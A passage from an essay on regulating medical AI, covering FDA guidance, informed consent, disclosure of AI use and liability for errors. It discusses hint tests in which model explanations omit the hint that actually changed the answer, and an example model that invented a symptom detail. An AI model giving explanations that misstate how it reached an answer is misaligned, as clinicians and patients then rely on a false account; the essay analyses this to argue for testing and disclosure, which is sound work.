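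The FDA's recommendation on missing data could do more for an individual patient. In the chest-pain case, the software should report that nobody has stated whether the tightness came on with exertion. A doctor who saw that would probably ask, and the answer would change the diagnosis. But the model in the example had invented that detail, so if it also listed the missing information, it could easily leave exertion out. A developer would need to check the patient's words separately.

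Faithfulness is even harder. The FDA's mammogram example suggests that clinicians should learn which variables influenced a recommendation, which is close to a demand for a faithful explanation. A developer might try to meet it by having the model write a paragraph about its reasons, but the tests with planted hints showed that such a paragraph can omit what determined the answer. The guidance sets no test for whether the named variables had any influence.

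A rule on faithfulness could require developers to run hint tests like these and publish the results. Suppose misleading hints changed 200 of 1,000 answers, and the explanation mentioned the hint in 50 of those 200. Readers would learn that when a hint changed the model's answer in these tests, the explanation left it out 75% of the time. They still couldn't tell whether a particular explanation was faithful, but they would have a reason not to treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

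### Disclosure and informed consent

Under the American doctrine of informed consent, doctors must give patients the information they need to accept or refuse treatment. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose risks a reasonable patient would consider significant. Some states instead require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

The argument for disclosing AI use extends this idea from risks to the source of the advice. A patient may want to know that software suggested her diagnosis for the same reason she may want to know that a trainee will perform her operation. She can then ask who checked the work, request a second opinion or refuse. On this view, her right to know does not depend on whether she makes a more accurate decision. If labels make people trust good advice less, that is a real drawback, but doctors may not withhold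 a serious risk just because the patient might react badly to it.

A sensible duty to disclose AI use would depend on how much the AI contributed, which a single label on every message can't show. A sceptic can object that doctors have always used tools, such as textbooks and dose calculators, without being expected to mention them. The comparison is fair when AI only retrieves a fact that the doctor then checks. It is weaker when AI proposes a diagnosis that the doctor could not have reached or verified herself, because the patient is then relying on the software's judgement.

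Informed consent also requires some understanding of what is disclosed. A patient who reads the accurate notice "AI generated this message" does not learn what errors are likely or what her alternatives are. A short statement would serve her better: "Software suggested this diagnosis from your written message. No doctor has examined you. Chest symptoms can be an emergency."

The consent argument is weakest as a reason to show patients a model's reasoning. If the explanation does not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, a patient who believes it does has consented on the basis of a false belief. Developers could partly avoid this by presenting the text as an argument for the diagnosis and stating that it may not describe how the model reached it. Respect for the patient then supports showing her the reasoning, provided it is labeled this way.

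### Who answers for an error

The main objection to relying on disclosure is that it moves responsibility from the company that built the software to the person who reads the advice. The independent-review test does this explicitly, by exempting software from device regulation because a clinician can examine the basis for its advice and use her own judgement. A mistake that gets through then looks like hers, and the developer has not had to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective.

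This would be fairer if clinicians had time to check. A doctor whose consultations are as short as those in the Kenyan trial can't examine validation studies for each recommendation, and she may face criticism whether she follows the software or ignores it. The FDA recognises part of the problem, and advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant details first. Shorter documents help, but she still can't learn from them whether her patient is one of the exceptions.

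A notice to check important information is harder to defend when it shifts that work to patients, who may have no way of doing it.

Disclosure need not excuse the developer. If a company publishes a finding that its chatbot underestimates the urgency of 15% of chest-pain cases, readers learn of the danger, but the finding also shows that the company knew about it. A regulator or an injured patient's lawyer could then ask why the company released the product without a fix. Companies might respond by testing or publishing less, which is a good reason to make the tests compulsory.

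Responsibility could instead depend on what each party can do. A patient can correct errors about her symptoms, a doctor can examine her and order tests, and a clinic can give the doctor enough time. Only the developer can run the same model on thousands of cases to find out where it fails, so a warning to the reader should not excuse the developer from that testing.
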